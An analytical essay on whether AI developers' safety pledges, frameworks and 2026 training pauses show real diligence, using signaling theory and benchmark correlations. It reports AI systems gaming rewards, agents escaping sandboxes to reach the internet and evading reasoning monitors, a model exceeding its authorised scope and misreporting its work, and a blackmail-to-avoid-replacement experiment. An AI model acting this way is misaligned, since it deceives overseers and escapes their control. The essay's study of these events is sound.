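# Public safety statements by AI developers: real assurance or the appearance of diligence

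## What AI developers announce, and the two meanings of assurance

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, regularly make public statements about safety. They publish policies on how they will handle dangerous models, warn about their own technology, sign pledges alongside competitors and heads of government, and sometimes alert the authorities or one another to a particular hazard. No law requires most of these statements, and promises made this way are usually called voluntary commitments. Defenders see the statements as evidence that developers are diligently managing the risks, while critics think they only give that appearance. Even if every statement is sincere, a developer that keeps its own promises may not know whether its competitors are keeping theirs.

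On 5 December 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on their websites. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, that they pose no immediate threat to the public, and that both companies had promptly reported them to the US government. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers) in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

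A reader can fairly safely conclude from this that the weaknesses exist. Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications, had announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The claim that there is no immediate threat also has official backing, but it is somewhat weaker because the NSA and two other agencies reached that assessment after consulting the technology companies.

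According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, both companies limited which of their own staff could see the findings and put stronger protections on their most powerful models. Neither disclosed how it had found the weaknesses or exactly when. Withholding the methods is sensible if the weaknesses are real, but it leaves outsiders with only the companies' word to rely on. The companies also had a reason to sound calm whatever the state of their controls. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the US government and the developers had coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

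### Four kinds of statement

The text of 5 December mixes several kinds of statement, and it helps to take them apart, because each kind can support different conclusions.

Some statements describe a developer's own conduct. The most important of these is the safety framework, a published policy saying which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI adopted one in 2023, the Preparedness Framework, and Anna Makanju, then its vice-president of global affairs, cited it as a model of safety practice in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Developers also publish reports with new models, describing what each model can do and where it fails. Other accounts appear in essays, as when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that his company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training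 its next model (the long first stage of building it) by six weeks. All of these statements concern things that the developer can know and outsiders mostly cannot.

A warning is a public statement that a danger exists or is near. Amodei's essay was mainly a warning. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes another from the same day, a memo by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably does what its makers intend, "may also be beyond our control". They wanted shared limits on how capable such systems may become, and they wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

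A warning of this kind shows only that the developer knows of a danger, or claims to. People often take it as a sign of responsibility, and perhaps it is one, but a company might warn because it has worked hard on the problem and found its own measures inadequate, or it might warn and do very little. Altman and Brockman's memo comes close to an admission that nobody yet has the danger under control, which is hardly evidence that OpenAI is handling it. Warnings also have less flattering explanations. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. Even if he is right, the danger could still be real.

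A notice is narrower than a warning. It is a message from one developer to others, or to those affected, about a specific danger or incident. Anthropic and OpenAI's reports to the US government about the encryption weaknesses were notices, and the public learned of them only afterwards. Somebody also briefed Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure. "Yes, it's a big deal," its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote. "No, we can't give you all the details yet." Within hours of the NSA's announcement, Cloudflare, Anthropic, OpenAI and five other companies jointly backed the government's call to upgrade.

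A notice is valuable for its detail. Someone who receives an exact description of a mathematical weakness can check it without trusting the sender. But the recipient cannot tell from a notice whether the sender has found other things and kept quiet about them.

The remaining kind is the joint pledge, in which several developers promise the same thing at once, normally at a government's invitation.

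### The main joint pledges

Four pledges account for most of the discussion. The earliest, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), contains eight commitments. More companies signed up that autumn, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The second pledge came out of an international AI summit in Seoul, and its text is in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The third is the voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, which Mascellino covered in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The fourth is the declaration that President Macron hosted in Paris six weeks later. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris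 Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the fullest list of its signatories.

| Date | Pledge | Who signed | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more companies in September 2023 | To test systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly on what they can and cannot do |
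| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Nine US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI) and seven from elsewhere (Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai); others later | To publish a safety framework, and to hold back any model whose risks they cannot keep below set thresholds |
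| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | To run internal controls on their models and have insiders, outside auditors and a board committee check them |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; nine states | To disclose models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting models down |

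Even the list of signatories is slightly uncertain. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies and six states, with the Japanese firm Sakana AI as the tenth company, while the Government of the Netherlands lists nine companies and nine states. For the Accord, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists SpaceX instead of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which appeared in the September reports.

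The differences between the lists of signatories matter more. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four pledges. Google and Meta signed all but the Paris pledge, and Microsoft signed all but the Accord. Zhipu.ai, which signed at Seoul, is the only Chinese developer among the original signatories of any of the pledges. A company that wants to know what its competitors have promised therefore has to check each pledge, and it will find that some competitors, including most Chinese ones, have made no such promise.

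The promises differ in strength as well as in membership. Only at Seoul did companies undertake, "in the extreme", to keep a model back altogether. The other pledges are mostly about testing, disclosure and controls, plus, at Paris, the means to shut a model down, which is different from a promise to use them. The Seoul promise has a weak point of its own. Each company sets the thresholds that would trigger it, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so a company that draws its thresholds generously can comply without ever holding anything back. (Researchers have since scored how well companies kept the promises of 2023, with uneven results.)

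### Assurance about oneself and assurance about others

The day after the Accord was signed, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that it should give people "more confidence" that every signatory's models will do what their makers intend. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces his post. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the stated purpose of the measures as raising the confidence of companies, customers and the public. That purpose does not distinguish between two things a person might be confident about.

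A developer has assurance about itself when it justifiably believes that it has done what it can, and assurance about others when it justifiably believes that they are complying too. The encryption case shows that a developer can have the first without the second. If Anthropic has locked down its findings exactly as it claims, it can be reasonably sure about its own conduct, but it still doesn't know whether a third developer's model has found the same weaknesses, or what that developer would do with them. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could, and the joint statement includes a reminder that "American labs are not the only research labs".

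A developer needs both kinds. It can get assurance about itself from its own tests and staff without publishing anything, although publishing may help if critics then find a hole in the reasoning. An outside auditor can also help, because the company may be wrong that its controls work. Assurance about others has to come from outside, and a developer needs it because holding back a model is expensive if competitors carry on, a problem that game theorists study in general form. Competitors do have some contact. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2026. Amodei evidently does not think contact and promises are enough. He wrote in the November essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

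Governments and the public are never in the developer's position, so the assurance they need is always about others, and they need it for every developer whose models could affect them. Governments are better placed to get it because they can ask for private briefings. In the encryption case the government had one, while the public got a general description and a promise of details later. At the time of the Seoul summit, Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto professor who works on technology and law, said that neither the public nor government leaders had the visibility to assess the risks of frontier models. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That expectation is reasonable only if the companies that are doing enough publish something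 that the others would not.

### When a statement counts as evidence

In economics, a signal is an observable statement or act from which others infer something they cannot see directly. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice and creates no commitment. A costly signal is a statement or act that would require a greater sacrifice from an insincere sender than from a sincere one.

Expense alone does not satisfy the last definition. If every signatory of a pledge pays the same membership fee, the fee does not distinguish companies with good safety controls from those with bad ones. Hiring an external auditor to check whether the controls work can distinguish them, because both kinds of company pay the auditor's bill but a company with bad controls also risks exposure. Amodei's six-week delay is harder to classify. If it happened, it was expensive, and a developer that cared only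 about speed would have been less willing to accept it. But the public received only a statement about the delay, which any developer could have made, whether or not it was true. The statement carries some weight because employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had been talking to reporters about their worries over internal models, so a false claim would have run some risk of contradiction.

A safety statement is evidence of compliance only to the extent that compliant companies are more likely to make it than non-compliant ones. "Compliant" here means that a company does what it has publicly promised. This is a weaker standard than safety, because a company can keep all its promises even if they are too weak to make it safe.

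To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 200 developers are compliant. Before hearing anything, an observer should put the chance that any given developer is compliant at 50%. Suppose also that 95% of compliant developers would sign a certain pledge, and that 80% of non-compliant ones would too, because signing is free and nobody checks. Then 95 compliant and 80 non-compliant developers sign, so about 54% of signatories are compliant. Learning that a developer has signed should therefore raise the observer's estimate by about four percentage points.

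Now suppose the pledge comes with inspections, and only 20% of non-compliant companies would risk signing. The signatories are 95 compliant companies and 20 others, so the compliant share is 95/115, or about 83%. The compliant companies are equally sincere in both cases, and the share differs only because of what the non-compliant ones would do. If *p* is the prior belief in compliance, *a* the rate at which compliant companies make the statement and *b* the rate at which non-compliant companies make it, the updated belief is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). When *a* and *b* are equal, the updated belief is still *p*, so the statement is worthless as evidence, however earnest it sounds.

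Declining to sign can be more informative than signing. In the case where 80% of non-compliant companies sign, the companies that do not sign are 5 compliant ones and 20 non-compliant ones, so an observer who sees a company decline should lower the probability that it is compliant from 50% to 20%. Applying that figure to Google and Meta over the Paris declaration would be rash, because the calculation assumes that compliant companies almost always sign. A company may decline an international declaration for reasons unrelated to its safety practices, and the US government did not sign the Paris declaration either.

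Signing several undemanding pledges is also weaker evidence than signing one demanding pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI have each signed four pledges. If 80% of non-compliant companies would sign each of these pledges, and each signature were independent evidence, four signatures would raise an observer's confidence in a company's compliance from 50% to about 67%, compared with 83% for a single demanding pledge. The actual increase would be smaller because the signatures are not independent, since a company willing to sign one pledge without meaning it will probably sign the next.

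## The case that public statements are evidence of diligence

People who trust developers' safety statements argue that breaking many of them has consequences. A published promise gives a company's staff, customers and regulators a standard to judge it by, and the company suffers if it falls short. A careless company should expect to fall short more often, so it has more reason to promise nothing. If that is right, the companies that do make promises are on average the more careful ones. People who make this argument can still accept that a statement proves very little if a company can break it without consequences.

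The economist Michael Spence set out the underlying logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity, and Spence assumed that education takes more effort for less productive applicants. In his worked example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. Getting *y* units of education takes effort equivalent to *y* in wages for the less productive worker, but only *y*/2 for the more productive one. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *t* units and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1. If *t* is between 1 and 2, the effort outweighs the raise for less productive workers but not for more productive ones, so only the more productive get the education. Employers are then right to read it as a sign of productivity, even if it taught nobody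 anything.

In Spence's model, if the required level of education, *t*, drops below 1, everybody gets the education and employers learn nothing from it. An undemanding safety pledge has the same problem, but a demanding one could distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers are considering a promise to hold back any model that fails a published safety test, and that each model held back costs $100 million. The careful developer expects one model in ten to fail, and the careless one expects five in ten, so the promise costs them an average of $10 million and $50 million per model, respectively. If a reputation for safety brings in an extra $30 million per model, only the careful developer gains by promising.

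The calculation assumes that the careless developer would keep its promise or lose about as much by breaking it. If it could break the promise unnoticed, it would make the promise too, so the defenders' case depends on developers facing a substantial penalty for breaking promises.

### How a promise becomes expensive

The argument as people now apply it to AI goes back largely to CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Its researchers were concerned with more than company promises. They worried that governments and companies competing to deploy AI would misjudge one another's intentions, and they recommended costly signals as a remedy. CSET counts a statement or action as costly if the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price for backing down. In practice this comes close to the definition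 used so far, because insincere senders are the likeliest to back down. The report distinguishes four mechanisms by when and how the sender pays:

- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish a retreat. CSET's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate models, and a safety framework works the same way.
- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when a company builds large testing facilities or a government requires developers to license and register their algorithms.
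- Installment costs fall due later. Examples are continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs also fall at the start, but the sender can earn them back over time, depending on what it does. CSET puts investment in more interpretable models here (models whose workings people can inspect).

Some of these mechanisms distinguish careful companies from careless ones better than others. A testing facility costs both kinds of company the same to build, so its price alone is weak evidence of which kind built it. Reducible costs fit Spence's model better because the same investment costs a sincere company less. A company that uses its interpretability research to find faults recovers some of the money, while one that funds the research for show does not. Installment costs provide little evidence at first, but observers learn more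 with each payment. A company that ties its hands incurs a cost only if it breaks its word and somebody notices and can do something about it.

CSET applied the mechanisms to three cases: military AI and autonomy, governments' promotion of "democratic AI" that respects human rights and privacy, and private companies' signals about developing and releasing large language models. The second case shows that a signal can have worse consequences for its sender than intended. By promoting its values, the US government risks alienating partners who do not share them and being accused of hypocrisy when it falls short. CSET is also cautious about companies' signals, because commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, and officials without technical context may misread what companies do. Openness can conflict with security, as it did when Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the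 methods behind their encryption findings.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that a signal, whatever the mechanism, works only if the community it is meant for interprets it as intended. A developer may delay a model at great expense out of caution, but if its competitors assume the model was just late, they learn nothing about the developer's caution.

### What a broken promise costs

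Defenders of public statements most often point to the damage a company's reputation would suffer if it broke its word. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes this as an implicit threat, because companies know that governments and the public are watching and that backsliding could bring outrage and then regulation. He adds that the threat only works if people keep watching, and in his own example the people watching had little power. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Three years later it took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and it dismissed employees who protested. In 2025 it formally withdrew the promise. The consequences fell mostly on the staff who had obtained the promise and tried to hold the company to it.

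OpenAI's handling of Astra, its most capable line of models, better supports the defenders. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had published that framework in 2023, long before it had a model the rule applied to. Under the framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Once testers had evidence that Astra might qualify, OpenAI had to slow down, dispute the evidence, or visibly abandon its own rule, whereas a developer with no published threshold could have carried on without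 explanation.

This episode only partly supports the case. OpenAI ran the evaluation and decided what the result meant, and no journalist or regulator made it act. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration "voluntarily". The published rule coincided with restraint and probably contributed to it, but the episode doesn't show what would have happened to a company that ignored its rule.

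The law might penalize developers where reputation does not. Wildeford cites *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, for the claim that promises can shape negligence cases. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers adopt a precaution because they promised to, a developer that skips it becomes easier to sue, even if it never made the promise. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think developers could be liable for carelessly letting a computer worm loose, for systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways, and for failing to take reasonable precautions against misuse.

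Wildeford's example of enforcement is a political consultant who used a faked recording of President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting. The US communications regulator fined the consultant $6 million and the telephone company that carried the calls $1 million. It issued both fines under existing telephone rules, so the case shows that old laws can apply to new uses of AI, but it isn't evidence that anyone has been penalized for breaking a safety promise.

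A company that breaks a promise may also face a claim that it deceived people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has done so over privacy promises. Facebook settled such charges in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaching the settlement. It is an open question whether a safety framework would count as the same kind of promise. Investors can also sue over false statements, and a company has many more potential claimants once the public can buy its shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (17 November 2026) reported that Anthropic's stock-market debut was days away and that OpenAI's listing had been postponed to 2027.

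Liability for deception gives more weight to specific factual claims, such as "We paused this training for two weeks," which a former employee could contradict under oath. It adds little to a statement that safety is central to the company's mission, because that would be hard to prove false in court. Legal risk also gives companies a reason to promise less or to include escape clauses, and a company that openly changes its policy before acting against it, as Google did in 2025, may not have deceived anyone.

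Defenders also argue that habit keeps safety checks in place. Once a company has hired a team, built tools and made its release schedule depend on a check, anyone who wants to remove it has to defend that decision to colleagues. OpenAI's framework has lasted in this way, and the company was still classifying new models under it in November 2026. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, but its monitoring of training kept growing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this monitoring expanded from a handful of automated detectors to a review of every training environment (the simulated tasks in which a model practises). Habit did not guarantee quality, though, because by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers had dismissed some correct alarms as false.

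### The restraint of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work they would otherwise have done, as we would expect if careful companies make sacrifices that careless ones avoid. Most of the measures concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

| Measure | When | What prompted it | When the public learned of it |
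|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model | February | The model was gaming its rewards | 31 August |
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | April, for about a month | Faulty environments were outrunning its checks | 31 August |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | A break-in by its own agents, and Astra's cyber abilities | 18 August |
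| Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, after the July incidents | Unauthorised access to real systems by its models | 31 August |
| OpenAI paused training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending 1 October | A research model had reached the internet | During the pause; its end on 23 October |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Poor results in its own tests | Late September |

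OpenAI's August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. It did give a figure for monitoring, which uses roughly one unit of computing for every five that the monitored model uses, although the proportion varies a good deal from task to task. This is an installment cost in CSET's sense, because OpenAI will keep paying it for as long as it keeps the monitors on. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the pause.

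Outsiders learned of the two-week pause only after it had ended, but they learned more from what followed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the largest run had restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI then released Astra in September, with its most advanced cyber capabilities limited to a small group of testers. These restrictions lasted longer than the delay to Astra, which was a matter of weeks.

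Anthropic's restraint was less public and in some respects went further. The company froze its training environments in April. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and it reinstated them only after repairs. All of this came before the July incidents, so they cannot have forced it. After those incidents Anthropic also paused outside evaluations and riskier training. By the end of August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review.

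The timing of Anthropic's disclosure weakens the case that a company's public statements reflect its conduct. On 19 August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Twelve days later, it disclosed that it had paused some of its own training for several weeks, and the dates suggest that this pause was under way, or had only just ended, when it spoke to Axios. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic had paused only higher-risk environments while OpenAI had paused more. But a reader in mid-August would have concluded that Anthropic had no need to pause training, when it was probably doing so. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had missed misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

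OpenAI announced its September training pause while the pause was still in force. During it, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that the agents had escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They exploited previously unknown software flaws and the company's own configuration mistakes. According to the summary of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company fixed these problems and moved its training and evaluation to offline environments. It resumed training on 1 October but told the public only on 23 October, so for three weeks anyone who relied on its last announcement would have believed that its most advanced training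 was still paused.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the only measure here that required OpenAI to give up a product. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. The company held it back because it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Outsiders could see that the model was not released in October, but they could not see the test results. The news came out through newspaper reports, which Moon (2026) also relied on in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

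OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If it had shelved GPT-6.1 purely out of concern about those two faults, one would expect the successor to be better on both. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, reports mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the September release, on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it had met when reporting on its work. That is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, though the card compares GPT-6.2 only with GPT-6, so it does not settle whether GPT-6.2 improved on the shelved version. OpenAI's safeguards also rely partly on monitoring the model's written reasoning, and in some tests GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 at evading that monitoring. OpenAI published these results itself, though a company interested only in appearances would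 have been tempted to withhold them.

### Was it diligence or pressure?

A critic can reply that when a company pauses after its own agents have broken into somebody else's computers, the pause shows embarrassment rather than diligence. The previous section's rule for updating beliefs shows how much this matters. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of diligent developers would pause after such an incident, and that 70% of careless ones would too, because carrying on would infuriate the press, the government and their own staff. An observer who thought a developer 50% likely to be diligent should raise that estimate only to about 56% after a pause. As with pledges, a refusal to pause would be stronger evidence, lowering the estimate to 25%.

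This objection doesn't apply to all of the restraint. Anthropic's rollback in February and its freeze in April came months before the July incidents, and a company that cared only about appearances would gain nothing from a measure it kept secret. But the public knows of these measures only because Anthropic described them in August, when it needed to explain why its models had misbehaved. OpenAI also had a reason besides the incident to slow Astra, since Astra had played no part in the break-in and the published framework called for stronger safeguards anyway. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 after test results, but it did so about a week after a research model had reached the internet, and it is hard to believe that this had no influence.

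Defenders can also accept that pressure explains much of the restraint. They argue that published promises work by exposing companies to pressure, so evidence of pressure partly supports their view. But restraint that depends on pressure should fade once attention moves elsewhere, and the evidence on this is mixed so far. Training resumed quickly both times, but Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tightened its default cyber restrictions for GPT-6.2, nearly two months after the September pause began. There is also some sign that concern inside the companies was real. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI company Every, told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that researchers were worried because the problem had turned out to be older and more widespread than they first thought.

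Another objection is that the public knows what these measures cost only from the companies' own claims. This is mostly true of the training pauses. OpenAI gave no figure for its "great cost", and a company might describe time it needed for repairs anyway as a pause. Pausing may even have cost less than continuing, if the alternative was another break-in.

An OpenAI employee who works on the safety of agents wrote on X that the past few months had been "hell" for the company's safety team and that he had missed his sister's wedding. etnet's *OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reported the post, and OpenAI confirmed that he worked there. His account supports the claim that the company put real effort into the problem, but it isn't evidence that the effort succeeded. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several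 new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Customers can check some of the drawbacks of safety measures for themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that the tighter limits on GPT-6.2 obstruct some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work. A security firm that used both models would notice and could switch to a competitor. This makes the limits better evidence of diligence than either training pause, because a developer indifferent to misuse would have little reason to make its newest product worse at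 something customers pay for. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is more ambiguous. Businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports what it did, so a developer that cared about safety only to keep its customers might also have held the model back.

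## The case that public statements only look like diligence

Critics think most safety statements are as ambiguous as the shelving of GPT-6.1, because outsiders would see the same thing whether or not the company cared about safety. Some accuse developers of safetywashing, which means presenting work or conduct as a safety gain when it is not one. A company can do this deliberately or without noticing.

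### Choosing what to test and report

A developer decides which tests to run on a model and which results to publish, so a report can be accurate and still mislead. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether standard safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) measure safety or mostly measure how capable a model is. If they mostly measure capability, a developer can raise its safety scores just by training a bigger model.

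The researchers first reduced each model's capability to a single number. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled them so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, and took each model's value on that combination as its capability score. The combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest.

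Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and measured how far the two rankings agreed. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)) when no models tie, where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 100% when the rankings match and −100% when one reverses the other. With five models, swapping the top two gives 90%. For comparison, the mathematics scores of two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as low.

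| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress on supervising models whose answers people struggle to check | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
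| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The negative figures mean that more capable models were more likely to flatter users and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. A developer launching a bigger model could therefore publish only accurate numbers and still appear to have made a safer model, by reporting its scores on the first four benchmarks and leaving out the last two.

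A company can sometimes choose between two measures of the same property. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. When the researchers compared chat models on a general-knowledge test, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with only 20.1% for calibration error alone. A company that reports Brier scores will therefore seem to improve its calibration with almost every larger model.

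Ren and colleagues cite the example of Google DeepMind, which presented results on the unambiguous questions in BBQ as a safety measure. BBQ includes those questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the reason for the improvement. But the improvement is poor evidence of diligence, because a careless developer that spent as much on computing would report it too. The figures also come from models available by 2024, and the correlations may have changed since. In 2025, Ren and several colleagues followed up with MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model's beliefs are accurate separately from whether it states them honestly under pressure to lie. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which supports the earlier warning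 about truthfulness scores. Their result also shows that researchers can build tests on which extra computing alone doesn't help.

The best reply is that developers do publish results that make them look bad, as OpenAI did when it reported that GPT-6.2 was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring. Such disclosures give some assurance, although readers still can't tell what a company left out. Developers also don't always frame results to flatter their products. In one well-known experiment, a model in an invented workplace resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who said that the point of the experiment was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The experiment may still be sound, but a result that researchers chose for its effect on an audience is a poor guide to how often models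 behave this way.

Publishing everything would not solve the problem either, if *Security practices in AI development* (2025), by the Charles University security researchers Spelda and Stritecky, is right. The paper examines the usual cycle of safety work, in which a developer trains a model on human judgements of its answers, has a "red team" try to provoke harmful behaviour, then trains the model again on whatever the team found. It argues that neither the training nor the red-teaming can guarantee safety. The people judging the answers are inconsistent and cannot anticipate every harmful ability, and the model may learn the wrong lesson from their judgements.

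Red teams can try only a tiny fraction of what users might ask. Spelda and Stritecky compare this with testing ordinary software. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁴⁰ possible paths, over a trillion, so testers must sample some and assume, without being able to check, that the rest behave similarly. Other researchers have also undone safety training with fewer than 100 further training examples.

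Spelda and Stritecky think that the routine itself makes safety claims acceptable by filling the gap between what the tools can do and what the public wants from them. The company acknowledges a concern and then points to the work already under way, which can turn red teaming into what they call "security theater". They suggest that the routine also shaped policy, because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on red teaming to identify dangerous abilities. (President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.)

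In the developers' defence, nobody can guarantee that a complicated product is safe by testing it. A test can still be serious if a bad result changes what the company does, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 seem to have met that standard. But saying that a model was tested is a much weaker claim than saying that it is safe. Anthropic, for example, admitted that its own audits had missed severe misalignment.

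### Ruling on one's own compliance

In autumn 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He thought the companies' culture was a deeper problem than any particular rule. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agreed and added that people determined to game a rule will always find a way. Gaming a rule is easier still for people who wrote it and also decide whether they have broken it.

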